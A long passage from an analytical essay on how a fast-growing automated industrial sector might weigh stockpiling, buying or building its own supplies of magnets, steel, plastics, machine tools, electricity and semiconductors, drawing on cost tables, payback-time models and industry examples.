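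The sector could buy half its magnets from a second supplier who charges 50% more, which adds $50 million a year. It could also redesign half its motors to use weaker, rare-earth-free magnets, at a net cost of $40 million a year. Storage and spoilage cost 5% of the value of any stock. To supply itself, the sector would need a mine and a refinery, which would cost about $300 million at the IEA's typical figures of $100,000 and $200,000 per tonne of yearly output, respectively. Suppose the metal and magnet plants cost another $300 million, running costs are $140 million a year, and 5% of the plant wears out each year. All figures in the table are in millions of dollars a year.

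| Protection | Cost at an 8% return | Cost at a 70% return | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Second supplier for half | 50 | 50 | 450 |
| Nine-month stock | 20 | 113 | 0 |
| Second supplier and a stock for the rest | 60 | 106 | 0 |
| Redesign half and a stock for the rest | 50 | 96 | 0 |
| Own production | 18 | 390 | 0 |

At a 70% return, a nine-month stock of magnets costs $113 million and gives the same protection as making them, which costs $390 million. A smaller stock combined with a redesign costs even less. Having no protection costs $900 million, so comparing only that with own production would favour building the mine. At an 8% return, own production is slightly cheaper than the nine-month stock. An ordinary country might therefore be right to build a magnet industry in circumstances where a fast-growing automated sector should stockpile magnets.

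The stock is worth having if the yearly chance of a nine-month refusal is more than about 1.3%, while own production is better than nothing only if that chance is more than 4.3%. The choice between them depends more on the length of the refusal than on its likelihood. With constant magnet use and a 70% return, a stock is cheaper than own production for refusals of up to about 31 months. If the sector kept growing by 70% a year during the refusal, it would use up its stock faster, and the limit would fall to about 20 months. At an 8% return and constant use, the limit is only about eight months.

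The IEA's real-world figures also support stockpiling. Countries outside China would spend more than $2.5 billion to buy a year's worth of the magnets and magnet materials they import from China, and about $200 million a year to hold them. Building enough mines, refineries and magnet plants to meet their own needs would take about $60 billion over a decade. The IEA also estimates that the October 2025 controls, if China enforced them fully, would put $6.5 trillion of yearly production at risk. That figure counts the full sales value of products that contain rare-earth magnets, assuming China grants no licences, so it is an upper limit on direct sales losses rather than an expected loss, but even a small fraction of it would justify a stockpile.

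A stockpile has to be in a form the sector can use. Dysprosium oxide is no help to a site that can't make magnets, and finished magnets fit only certain motors. The sector also has to buy before a supplier refuses, because afterwards it may face a price 16 times as high or find nobody willing to sell.

If the sector's needs double every year while magnet output grows by 5%, stockpiles only postpone a permanent shortage. The sector could first help its suppliers expand by lending them money or promising to buy a fixed quantity for ten years. Many rare-earth projects are stuck because lenders want committed customers and customers want to see a working plant. A buyer with large, predictable needs could get these projects moving while its own robots kept building what they make best. Once even well-funded suppliers couldn't keep up, the sector would have to make its own magnets. It would have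 to start preparing before then, because mines and refineries take years to build.

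## Capital intensity: steel, chemicals, machine tools and electricity

In the magnet example, stockpiling was better because a mine and a refinery tie up capital that a fast-growing sector could use better elsewhere. Steelworks, chemical plants and power stations tie up far more capital, but nobody can stockpile nine months of electricity.

Capital intensity and payback time both describe how much plant an industry needs, but they can differ by a factor of ten or more. Capital intensity compares the value of the whole plant with its yearly output. Payback time counts only the industry's own product. A steelworks' payback time is how long it must run to make the steel for another steelworks, including the steel in the machines and the steel that other industries use up in building them.

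Suppose a steelworks sells $100 million of steel a year and building a second one would cost $56 million. Nearly seven months of sales would cover that. But if only $5 million of the cost is for steel, the works can make all the steel for the second one in 18 days. Other industries have to supply the rest, such as cranes, motors and furnace linings.

### What a short payback time means

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder uses the input-output model to calculate payback times. This version of the model has factories running almost around the clock and leaves out plant that exists only for human staff, such as offices. In the last column, every industry runs on electricity from solar farms.

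| Industry | Payback today (years) | In days | Payback with solar power (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 0.111 | 41 | 0.011 |
| Electric power | 0.082 | 30 | 1.566 |
| Machine tools | 0.079 | 29 | 0.079 |
| Machine shops | 0.052 | 19 | 0.053 |
| Iron and steel | 0.050 | 18 | 0.053 |
| Compute | 0.028 | 10 | 0.028 |

An industry's growth rate can't exceed one divided by its payback time, which gives steel a ceiling of 20 per year. The whole economy in the model grows at only 1.15 per year, doubling in about seven months. This is much slower than any single industry's ceiling because each ceiling assumes that all the other industries already have the plant they need. For example, a steelworks can make the steel for a copy of itself in 18 days, but may then have to wait months for the cranes.

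Solar power raises the payback time for electricity to almost 19 months because making silicon panels takes a lot of electricity, while a gas-fired station gets most of its energy from fuel. The whole economy's growth rate then falls to 0.48, a doubling time of about 17 months. If energy were free, the rate would rise from 1.15 to about 1.5, and industries such as machine tools and steel would become the main constraint.

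None of this shows that a newcomer could run the plant. Compute has the shortest payback time in the table because the industry is data centres, and building a data centre takes very little computing. It does take a great many chips, but the calculation doesn't account for how hard they are to make. The figures for steel come from mills with experienced operators, and the model assumes that robots can do whatever those operators did.

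The data are also coarse. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* explains that official statistics on plant cover only about 70 groups of industries, so the model gives each of its 398 industries the capital intensity of the group it belongs to. A maker of grinding machines gets the same figure as a maker of farm machinery.

Company accounts provide a separate check on capital intensity. NYU Stern's *Cash Flow Drivers by Sector (US)* (2026) lists American companies' yearly sales per dollar of invested capital. Inverting its figures gives 51 cents of capital per dollar of yearly sales for machinery, 56 cents for steel, 67 cents for basic chemicals, $2.70 for power and $5 for renewable energy. Electricity today has a similar payback time to machine tools, but it needs about five times as much capital per dollar of sales. The make-or-buy formula uses capital intensity because the sector has to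 pay for the whole power station, not only the electricity used to build it.

### Why small plants cost more per tonne

The sector's first plants would probably be small. According to AIChE's *Applying Scaling Laws in Process Engineering* (2019), cost estimates in the chemical industries rely largely on formulas that relate cost to size. The best known is the six-tenths rule:

*cost of plant B* = *cost of plant A* × (*capacity of B* ÷ *capacity of A*)^0.6

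Plant cost rises roughly with capacity to the power of 0.6, so a plant with a tenth of the capacity costs about a quarter as much, or 2.5 times as much per tonne of yearly capacity. The exponent varies from plant to plant. A worked example in Process Engineering's *Cost/Capacity Relationships from First Principles* gives 0.64.

Much of the saving comes from geometry. Chemical Engineering's *Why Big Always Wins* points out that most vessels start as flat material. Doubling a tank's length, width and height takes four times as much sheet metal but gives eight times the capacity, so the metal needed scales with capacity with an exponent of two-thirds. High-pressure vessels save less, because a wider vessel also needs thicker walls.

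Building a larger plant saves little per unit of capacity if the plant grows by adding identical units. An aluminium smelter is made up of similar cells and a solar farm of similar panels, so one a tenth the size costs only a little more than a tenth as much. Such plants have a small minimum efficient scale even if they are very capital-intensive, while plants that produce ethylene, the gas used to make most common plastics, have a large one.

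A fast-growing sector is only temporarily too small to build efficient plants. Under the six-tenths rule, each doubling in plant size cuts the capital cost per tonne by 24%. A sector that needs 100,000 tonnes of plastic this year and doubles every year will need 1.6 million tonnes in four years. If it buys plastic until then, it can build one large plant at a third of the capital cost per tonne of a plant sized for this year's needs. It could also build the large plant now and sell the surplus, but most of its capital would then go toward making plastic for others.

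### Steelworks and a plastics plant

A steelworks that starts from ore must first remove the oxygen from it. Most do this in a blast furnace, with coke made from coal. A works that starts from scrap skips this stage and melts the metal in an electric furnace. The table compares recent plants, using rounded figures their owners announced. The Louisiana works is still a plan and would use natural gas instead of coke.

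| Plant | Starts from | Yearly capacity (million tonnes) | Cost | Cost per yearly tonne | Building time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucor, Missouri (reinforcing bar) | Scrap | 0.34 | $250 million | $730 | About 2 years |
| U.S. Steel, Arkansas (sheet) | Mainly scrap | 2.7 | $3 billion | $1,100 | Under 3 years |
| Hyundai Steel, Louisiana (sheet) | Ore | 2.7 | $5.8 billion | $2,150 | About 3 years planned |
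| Hoa Phat, Vietnam (sheet) | Ore | 5.6 | $3.4 billion | $600 | About 3½ years |
| Golden Triangle, Texas (polyethylene) | Ethane gas | 2.0 | $8.5 billion | $4,250 | 3–4 years planned |

The works in Arkansas and Louisiana have the same capacity and make similar products, but the ore-fed one costs about twice as much to build. Hoa Phat's works in Vietnam is also ore-fed, yet it is the cheapest of all per tonne. Location and wages seem to matter at least as much as the choice of process. A sector with robot builders might get closer to the Vietnamese cost anywhere.

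Nucor's mill is an exception to the six-tenths rule. Scaling down the cost of the Arkansas works by that rule gives about $870 million for a mill of this size. Nucor paid less than a third of that, partly because prices were lower when it built the mill around 2019, but mostly because reinforcing bar needs much simpler rolling equipment than sheet for cars. A small sector could likewise make its own bars and beams for construction and buy sheet.

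A fast-growing automated sector that used scrap-fed mills would have to buy nearly all its scrap from the human-run economy. If its machines last ten years and it doubles every year, the machines it scraps this year are only about a thousandth of what it is now building. Scrap is cheaper than steel, so buying scrap instead raises closure by value, but full self-sufficiency requires the more expensive ore-fed plant.

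Polyethylene ties up far more capital than steel. The Texas plant costs more than four years' sales at a polyethylene price of about $1,000 a tonne, while the Arkansas steelworks costs about 1.4 years' sales at a steel price of $800 a tonne. With a 70% internal return, the capital charge on polyethylene would be almost $3,000 a tonne, about three times its price.

Building time adds to these costs because money spent on a half-finished plant earns nothing. Companies spend it gradually, so *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* counts the average wait as half the construction time. At a 70% annual return, each dollar spent on a three-year project has effectively cost $2.20 by opening day, compared with $1.14 for a six-month project. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could finish most factory buildings in three to six months.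 Building a steelworks in six months instead of three years would roughly halve its effective cost, even if the equipment got no cheaper. But concrete and furnace linings need time to harden, and some specialised equipment takes more than a year to arrive.

### Machine tools

Machine tools such as lathes, milling machines and grinders make the metal parts of nearly every other machine, and of each other, so a shortage of them slows everything else the sector builds. Binder expects a shortage at the start of an industrial explosion, because today's economy makes few of the machine tools that robot production would need. This is compatible with a payback time of 29 days, because the stock of machine tools can multiply quickly but starts from a low level.

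The frame of a machine tool is usually a heavy iron casting, which a foundry can make easily. The spindle, which holds and spins the cutting tool or the workpiece, is much harder to make. Its bearings must keep it centred to within a few micrometres, sometimes less, while they heat up and expand. The screws and rails that guide the moving parts need similar accuracy over a much greater length. Manufacturers grind them in rooms kept at a steady temperature, because a metre of steel grows by about 12 micrometres for each degree Celsius it warms. The machine also needs finely marked scales to measure its position and a controller to correct it, so it depends on chips as well.

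A machine tool can pass on its errors to the parts it makes. When a simple lathe cuts a screw thread, any unevenness in the lathe's own guiding screw appears in the new thread. If each generation of lathes had errors 10% larger than the last, the errors would be 2.6 times as large after ten generations.

Machinists have long had methods that produce more accuracy than they start with. To make a flat surface, for example, they rub three metal plates together in pairs and scrape away the high spots. They use three because two plates can fit perfectly when one bulges where the other dips, but three can all fit each other only if they are flat. Manufacturers now also measure a machine's errors with a laser and program the controller to compensate for them. So a sector could make machine tools as good as the ones it bought, but it would need measuring instruments and a lot of slow, careful finishing.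 AI might be good at the finishing, since it could record the effect of every scraping stroke.

Even established manufacturers seem to find the most precise work hard. FANUC still has people assemble its spindles, and China, the largest producer of machine tools, imports many of the most precise ones.

The sector doesn't use up a grinding machine the way it uses up chips and magnets, so one very accurate imported grinder can finish the screws for hundreds of ordinary lathes. The sector could cast frames and assemble simple machines early on, buy the bearings, scales and controllers for them, and keep a few of the best imported machines for the most demanding parts. The sector's import share would fall long before it could make a first-class grinder.

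### Electricity

Electricity is the most capital-intensive of these inputs. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, large solar farms cost a global average of about $700 per kilowatt in 2024. If a kilowatt of panels yields 1,500 kilowatt-hours a year, the sector ties up 47 cents of capital for each kilowatt-hour of annual output. At a 70% return, the capital charge is 33 cents per kilowatt-hour, excluding batteries, compared with the roughly 8 cents American factories pay for grid power.

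Gas does better on this measure. A gas-fired plant that costs $2,000 per kilowatt and runs 85% of the time has a capital charge of about 19 cents per kilowatt-hour, plus two or three cents for fuel. A sector with a high internal return should prefer plants that are cheap to build and expensive to run, which is one reason fossil fuels allow faster growth in Binder's model. They would also cause enormous carbon dioxide emissions. By 2025, buyers of large gas turbines were waiting years for delivery.

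On cost alone, the sector should buy from the grid for as long as it can, but a grid can deliver only so much power to one region. A sector that starts with a gigawatt, about the output of one large nuclear reactor, and doubles every year would need 64 gigawatts after six years, three-quarters of the highest demand Texas has ever recorded. Grid companies would have to expand faster than any large grid has in modern times. In Binder's model of the transition, described in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, machinery and metal production double within months while utilities grow most slowly. Electricity takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

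The sector could afford to generate its own power at these prices. Suppose electricity at 8 cents makes up 3% of the cost of new capacity. At 33 cents, that cost would rise by about 9%, which is much better than leaving finished factories without power. Solar farms also suit a small sector because it can add panels a few at a time, whereas with nuclear power it would have to wait for a huge plant to open. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took more than ten years to build and cost over $30 billion.

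A sector that installs imported solar panels makes its own electricity but still depends on panel factories. The panels account for most of the long payback time, which a different design could shorten dramatically. Today's panels take about a year to produce the energy that went into them, largely because they have to survive outdoors for 25 years. In a sector that doubles every few months, a panel needs to last only long enough to help build its successors. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* therefore sketches a thin, light panel that lasts for one year. Such panels, with storage and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, would take about ten days to produce the energy that went into the whole system.

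That result counts only energy, and Binder warns against taking the precise numbers too seriously. The design needs a kind of solar cell that nobody yet produces at scale. It also needs factories, and even though the design was chosen for speed, those for electronics take longer than those for metal to handle as much energy as went into building them. An aluminium smelting cell takes 16 days, while a plant that makes the silicon switches for power converters takes 151 days.

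### Old technology or deep markets?

There is a reasonable case for making bulk goods early, because steelmaking and basic chemistry are old technologies with expired patents, plenty of handbooks, and contractors who will design and deliver a complete plant. Hoa Phat started in 1992 as a dealer in construction machinery and now runs some of the largest steelworks in South-East Asia. An automated sector that can learn from every published source should learn at least as fast as Hoa Phat did.

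Documentation doesn't remove all the difficulty of starting up a steel mill. Steel Dynamics, one of the most experienced American operators of scrap-fed mills, opened a $1.9 billion mill in Texas in 2022, and two years later it was still running well below capacity. But this was a delay of a few years in a process that works, and nobody doubted that the mill would eventually make good steel.

A stronger objection is that easy learning reduces only the learning cost in the make-or-buy formula, while the main cost of bulk goods is capital. AI also has less room to improve these processes than most others. Binder notes that the best iron and aluminium plants use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy, a ratio that has barely changed in decades. The sector would gain more from applying its skills to gearboxes or machine tools, where design and careful assembly make up more of the cost.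 The cheapest way for it to make steel might be to copy older mills that used more workers and less machinery, since it would have plenty of robots to do the workers' jobs.

The case for continuing to buy a product depends on how much of it sellers can spare, which varies widely between products. The OECD put the world's unused steelmaking capacity at about 600 million tonnes in 2024. If the sector buys a million tonnes this year, worth about $800 million, and doubles its purchases every year, it will need that much in about nine years. If it instead starts by spending $800 million on machine tools and doubles that every year, its purchases will match the industry's entire worldwide sales, roughly $80 billion a year, in under seven years. It would also probably need more machinery than metal, since machinery is two and a half times as large as primary metals in Binder's self-expanding economy.

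Even a 50% tariff, like the one the United States introduced in 2025, would raise the price of steel only from $800 to $1,200 a tonne, still below the $1,450 at which steel becomes worth making in the earlier example.

Deep markets exist mainly for ordinary grades, though. Far fewer mills make the thin silicon steel used in motor cores than make reinforcing bar, so a sector that builds millions of motors could run short of it even while many steelmakers had spare capacity. The sector might then build a rolling and finishing line for that one grade and buy in the slabs, which would tie up much less capital than a complete steelworks.

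## Technical difficulty: chips and the machines that make them

An automated sector can put off making ordinary steel because steelmaking will be just as easy to learn later. But chipmaking takes so long to learn that the sector might have to start years before it wanted to stop buying chips, and only a handful of companies could teach it to make the most advanced ones.

An engineer can judge technical difficulty by how many steps a process has, how small its tolerances are, how pure its materials must be, and how many firms supply each step, though no single number measures it. Perhaps the most useful measure is how long a new plant takes to reach a good *yield*, the share of its chips that work, because all the other difficulties affect that time.

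The more steps a process has, the more reliable each step must be. The flexible cup of a strain-wave gearbox takes about 13 steps. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, nearly 99% of the cups are good. If a chip took 1,000 steps at the same reliability, only 37% of chips would work, and a yield of 70% would require fewer than four failures in 10,000 steps. In *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an engineer who develops AI for a Samsung chip plant in the United States puts the actual number of steps in the thousands and adds that a change at step 50 might cause defects at step 350.

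Yield also depends on the size of the chip, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, with *D* of them per square centimetre, a chip of area *A* works with probability

*yield* = e^(−*D* × *A*)

The defect rates in this table are illustrative.

| | Small motor controller (0.1 cm²) | Large AI chip (8 cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced plant, 0.1 defects per cm² | 99% | 45% |
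| Beginner, 1 defect per cm² | 90% | 0.03% |

A beginner could use nearly all the motor controllers it made, but would get about one perfect AI chip from every 46 wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made. Chip makers can still use some faulty large chips by switching off the defective parts.

According to the Samsung engineer, plants at the leading edge have historically taken one to two years to reach a good yield. A wafer can take months to pass through all the steps. If it takes three months, two years allow only eight rounds of trial and correction, however quickly an AI analyses the results. The sector could test many settings at once to learn more from each round, or repeat short parts of the process without finishing the chips. Engineers already do both, but AI could probably plan these tests better.

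### From quartz to a packaged chip

The silicon in a chip starts as fairly ordinary quartz. A furnace removes the oxygen, leaving crude silicon. A chemical plant turns this into a gas, distils it and turns it back into solid silicon with less than one foreign atom in a billion. Another furnace melts the purified silicon in a crucible and slowly draws out a single crystal, and saws cut the crystal into wafers.

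The crucible needs much rarer quartz, because impurities in the quartz would end up in the crystal. The Machine Behind AI, an online book about the AI supply chain, estimates that two mines at Spruce Pine in North Carolina supply 70–90% of the world's quartz of this grade. Hurricane Helene interrupted production at both in 2024.

In the chip plant, or *fab*, one machine coats the wafer with photoresist and another, the lithography machine, projects part of the circuit onto it. A developer washes away some of the resist. Other machines then etch the exposed silicon, add metal or insulation, or implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts. The fab repeats this cycle for dozens of layers. In an advanced chip, each layer has to line up with the one below to within a few nanometres. The air must contain no more than 10 or 100 particles of half a micrometre or larger per cubic foot.

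The finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which a laser produces by hitting about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. Mirrors direct the light, because lenses would absorb it. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. According to the Samsung engineer, each costs about $300 million, weighs 180 tons and takes seven to nine months to assemble and install. The essay gives ASML's output as about 65 machines a year in one place and 65 a quarter in another. The yearly figure is much closer to the 44 that ASML sold in 2024. LongPort reports that Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, thinks output of fewer than 100 machines a year could become the main limit on AI computing after 2028.

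Finally, the manufacturer tests the chips, cuts them apart and mounts each on a base that connects it to a circuit board. AI chips also need stacks of fast memory beside them.

| Step | Suppliers for leading-edge AI chips | Suppliers for older chips |
|---|---|---|
| Quartz for crucibles | Mainly two mines in one district | The same |
| Wafers | Two Japanese firms make about half | The same, plus more makers of small wafers |
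| Photoresist | A few firms, mostly Japanese | Also Korean and American firms |
| Lithography machines | ASML | ASML, Nikon and Canon |
| Mirrors and lasers for EUV | Zeiss and Trumpf, both German | Not needed |
| Chip production | TSMC, Samsung and Intel, with SMIC close behind | Dozens of firms |
| Stacked memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Not needed |
| Insulating film for the base | Ajinomoto makes nearly all of it | Often not needed |

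Some large chip makers have decided that making the most advanced chips isn't worth the effort. The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023) notes that United Microelectronics in Taiwan and GlobalFoundries in the United States chose not to compete at the leading edge, although both have experienced staff.

### Which chips a robot needs

Chip makers name their processes after lengths, such as 3 or 28 nanometres. A lower number means smaller transistors, which do more computing for the same area and energy, although the names no longer match any particular measurement on the chip. Most AI chips use processes of 5 nanometres or below. A chip that controls a motor typically uses a process between 40 and 180 nanometres, and the power transistors that switch the motor's current are coarser still.

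A robot's body therefore needs many chips but hardly any advanced ones. If each of the 78 actuators in Tesla's Optimus had its own standard drive circuit, the robot would need 78 controllers and 468 power transistors. The main exception is the chip that runs the AI, which can be in the robot or, as in Binder's main case, in a data centre.

Chips made with older processes still have plenty of buyers. According to Stratechery's *Chips and China*, the Taiwanese company TSMC invented the business of making chips for other companies, and most of the customers it gained by doing so didn't need the latest process.

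On a rough estimate, an early sector would need few wafers. Suppose it adds a million robots like Optimus a year, and each motor controller covers 0.1 square centimetres. A standard 300-millimetre wafer holds the controllers for about 80 robots, so the sector would need 12,500 wafers a year. An older fab that makes 40,000 wafers a month could supply them with 2.6% of its output.

For the AI chips, *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that a thousand trillion operations a second is plausibly enough to match a human brain. One server with eight AI chips could then control 30 robots working around the clock, and a million robots would need about 267,000 chips. If each wafer yields 45 usable chips, that is about 5,900 wafers, or 2.5% of the yearly output of an advanced fab that makes 20,000 a month. Memory chips would be needed as well.

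At this size, either fab would be about 40 times too large for the sector, which would have to double about five more times to fill it. Power transistors, memory and many sensors also need their own manufacturing processes, so one fab couldn't supply everything. But Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude, and if robots needed 100 times as much computing, the sector could fill two and a half advanced fabs straight away.

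### What countries have achieved

Countries that want their own chip industries have mostly found it easier to supply money than skill. In 2021, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, and the Boston Consulting Group estimated that for every major region to make all its own chips would take at least $1 trillion of extra investment and raise chip prices by 35–65%. The association had a reason to stress the cost because its members benefit from open trade. The estimate also doesn't show how long the work would take.

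A trillion dollars no longer looks impossible, since in 2024 the same two organisations expected companies to invest about $2.3 trillion in fabs worldwide by 2032. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* puts TSMC's capital spending over five years at $150 billion, which paid for all of its 5- and 3-nanometre capacity. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, could have covered the last three years of that spending with its 2025 earnings.

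The United States once made all the world's chips. Its share of manufacturing capacity fell to about 40% in the 1990s and is now 10%, according to ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller*. Congress passed the CHIPS Act to reverse the decline, providing $39 billion for factories and billions more for research and training (Thomas 2022, *A Semiconductor Strategy for the United States*).

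TSMC's first Arizona fab shows how fast experts can copy a process they already run. TSMC began building it in 2021 and planned to start production in 2024. In 2023 it postponed the start to 2025, saying it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the equipment. It also sent technicians from Taiwan. Production of 4-nanometre chips began in late 2024 after all, about three and a half years after construction started. In trial production that autumn, the yield was about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan.

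TSMC already had the process, the suppliers and experienced staff, so a newcomer should expect to take longer. Even experienced firms can fail for years when the process is new. Intel planned to sell chips made on its 10-nanometre process in 2016 but didn't produce them in large numbers until 2019.

China is the best test of how far a latecomer can get with plenty of money and limited access to foreign machines. It set up a large national chip fund in 2014. This was roughly its position at the start of 2026:

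| Product | China's position |
|---|---|
| Older logic and power chips | About 30% of world capacity, and growing fast |
| Memory | Ordinary memory in large volumes, but behind on stacks for AI |
| 7-nanometre chips | In production without EUV |
| 5-nanometre class | A first phone chip in late 2025, also without EUV |
| Older lithography machines | Coarse ones in production and finer ones on trial, with many still imported |
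| EUV machines | A prototype that produces the light but hasn't made a working chip |

The best-known Chinese success is the phone chip that SMIC, China's largest chip maker, produced for Huawei in 2023. SMIC made it on a 7-nanometre process, using older imported lithography machines. SemiAnalysis' *China AI and Semiconductors Rise* compared one of the chip's processor cores with the same core in an American chip that Samsung made on a 4-nanometre process, and found them about equal in speed and power use. SemiAnalysis attributed this partly to Samsung's poor yield and SMIC's good one. It thought the whole chip would have been close to the best available in 2021.

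With imported machines, SMIC is thus only a few years behind, but China's lithography industry has much further to go. A team that included former ASML engineers built China's EUV prototype, which Reuters described in December 2025. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006 and took another 13 years to get EUV into high-volume production. An automated sector would probably also learn to run a fab well before it learned to build the machines inside.

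### What the textbooks leave out

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, discuss the role of tacit knowledge in an interview with Clara Collier (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*). Lee thinks that if every worker in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings keep a particular machine from causing a certain fault, and he doubts that textbooks contain such details.

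Cotra replies that AI systems would have trained on this work before they had to do it alone, because automating a skilled worker's job is profitable. Cotra also says that AI might become good enough at learning in general to read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee wonders whether automating the workers would pay that well, because he suspects that fabs have already automated most routine tasks and keep people mainly to deal with faults. Cotra answers that AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, so there will be strong pressure to build more fabs, and know-how is one of the things they lack. Lee agrees that people will try. Collier raises a harder problem for the first reply, which is that the chip industry depends on thousands of upstream products, and few of them are valuable enough for anyone to train an AI on. Cotra expects general-purpose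 robots to handle those, so her case for the less profitable parts of the supply chain depends on the second reply.

Even if a chipmaker trains an AI on its own machines, the automated sector may not get the resulting knowledge. TSMC, for example, would have no reason to share it with a sector that wants to stop buying its chips. The sector could get around this if TSMC's fabs became part of it, since it would then have both the know-how and the machines.

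The sector could also pay people to teach its AI. The podcast episode *How the Semiconductor Industry Actually Works* includes the argument that China could easily obtain fab recipes by hiring TSMC's engineers, who don't earn enormous salaries. An automated sector could also attract engineers with high salaries, since a few hundred million dollars a year would be small next to the cost of a fab. But it would depend on human labour until its AI had learned what the engineers know, and some might refuse or face legal limits on what they could share.

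Lee's thought experiment is too pessimistic in assuming that a sector would lose every expert overnight, but too optimistic in assuming that the machines would survive. *Slowing Moore's Law* considers the opposite case, in which someone destroys every fab but research continues. Chips would then be made by hand in small batches, and each advance would make them more expensive. A fully self-sufficient sector would need to know how to run a fab and be able to replace everything in it.

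Experts disagree about whether people or machines limit chip production now. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt expect a shortage of skilled people to be the main bottleneck over the next decade, although they think a significant expansion is plausible. The Samsung engineer thinks technicians are a minor constraint because most can train within two years, and that equipment supply and the slow work of improving yield matter more. AI would help far more if skilled people are the main bottleneck.

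In the pessimistic case, the engineer guesses that advanced chip capacity would grow by 17–18% a year over the next two or three years instead of 14%, even if AI did all office work at ten times human speed and capable humanoid robots were available. If the faster growth continued for longer, a sector that started with 1% of advanced capacity and doubled every year would need all of it after about 8.7 years instead of 8.2. The engineer largely takes today's equipment makers as given, but an automated sector might build new factories for their parts. The engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML go from making about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years.

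### Would leading-edge chips slow everything else?

One objection to Binder's estimate of how fast an automated economy could grow is that advanced chip production might be harder to double every year than anything else. On this view, chip making is so complex, and its equipment takes so long to arrive, that even enormous spending might not speed it up enough. Chips could well delay the economy's fourth doubling even if they don't delay the first.

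Binder, posting as djbinder, replied in the online discussion that the estimate concerns an economy already arranged for fast growth, in which chip plants are a small part of all capital. If fabs take a long time to build, the economy can start more of them. If each fab took three years to build, with spending spread evenly over that time, and the sector doubled every year, it would have about 2.4 times as much capital in unfinished fabs as in working ones. If working fabs were 1% of its capital, working and unfinished fabs together would be about 3.4%, which it could easily afford.

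The sector would also have to order enough fabs today to meet eight times its present needs, and ASML and the other suppliers would have to deliver the equipment. In the first few years, the sector couldn't guarantee delivery by spending more money. Binder's reply is therefore stronger for a mature sector than for one that still buys its machines. Binder also conceded that the model might miss a chip shortage because it counts chips as part of a larger industry. He further conceded that the estimate assumes AI needs roughly as much computing as a brain.

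The assumption about how much computing AI needs may matter more than anything about fabs. At Carlsmith's central estimate, a robot working around the clock needs about $14,000 of data-centre equipment. If AI took 1,000 times as much computing, each robot would need $14 million of equipment. Binder accepts that this could slow growth considerably, but doesn't expect the slowdown to last because the cost of running AI models keeps falling.

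Production of leading-edge chips may also be harder to expand than production of other chips. The EUV machines used to make them come from one company, while many firms can build fabs for older processes. A sector short of AI chips might still have all the motor controllers it needed. It could keep expanding if it found a way to run its AI on less advanced chips, or to make advanced ones without EUV.

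### Older chips and electron beams

If sellers refused to supply AI chips, the sector would have a few years to find a substitute. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimates that these chips last about five to seven years. Existing robots could keep working for most of that time, but new ones would have no chips to run on.

One way is to use older lithography more intensively. The narrowest line that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is

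*width* = *k* × *λ* ÷ *NA*

where *λ* is the wavelength of the light, *NA* measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and *k* depends on the process. With *k* at 0.28, the best older machines, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an *NA* of 1.35, print lines of about 40 nanometres. A standard EUV machine, with 13.5 and 0.33, prints lines of about 11. The older machines can still make finer patterns if the fab divides a layer into several exposures and shifts each one slightly. This is *multi-patterning*, which SMIC used for Huawei's chip and which Web Directions' *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* lists among the alternatives to EUV. It adds steps, and every extra exposure has to line up with the others, so it costs more and usually lowers the yield.

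The sector could also run its AI on chips that are easy to make. Google's first AI chip, in use since 2015, was made on a 28-nanometre process and performed up to 92 trillion simple operations a second on at most 75 watts. About eleven of them would match the thousand trillion operations a second in Carlsmith's estimate, at roughly twice the power that Binder's data centres use. A million robots would then need some 90,000 wafers, about 15 times as many as with modern chips but a fifth of what an older fab makes in a year. Today's models would run much more slowly than the chip's peak speed would allow, because it fetches data from memory slowly. A new design could partly fix that. If AI needs only as much computing as a brain, older chips might still be good enough.

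The sector would have to start redesigning its chips early. Bain's *Technology Report* says that moving a design to another process takes 12 to 18 months. AI might do the design work in weeks, but the test wafers would still take months.

Electron beams can draw very fine patterns without EUV. The beam writes the circuit directly onto the resist, like a pen, so the machine needs no tin droplets, special mirrors or masks (the stencils that hold the pattern in ordinary lithography). Chip makers already use electron beams to make masks, but not to mass-produce chips, because writing a whole wafer takes too long. Some people who think about self-sufficient AI suggest that it might accept slower production because the machines are simpler to build.

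A single beam writes very slowly. The writing time is the area to expose, times the charge each square centimetre of resist needs, divided by the beam's current. If the pattern covers a quarter of a 300-millimetre wafer, or 177 square centimetres, and the resist needs 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, a beam of 10 nanoamperes would take about 20 days to write one layer. An EUV machine exposes about 200 wafers an hour.

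Using more beams speeds up the writing. The Dutch company Mapper developed a machine with about 65,000 beams, designed to write one wafer an hour, but the company went bankrupt in 2018 before any chip maker used the machine for mass production. The table shows how many machines would have to run all year to write the finest 15 layers of the AI chips for a million robots, again at Carlsmith's central estimate.

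| Method | Wafer layers per hour | Machines needed |
|---|---|---|
| EUV | 200 | One, for less than three weeks |
| 65,000 beams, if they worked as planned | 1 | 10 |
| Single beam | 0.002 | About 5,000 |

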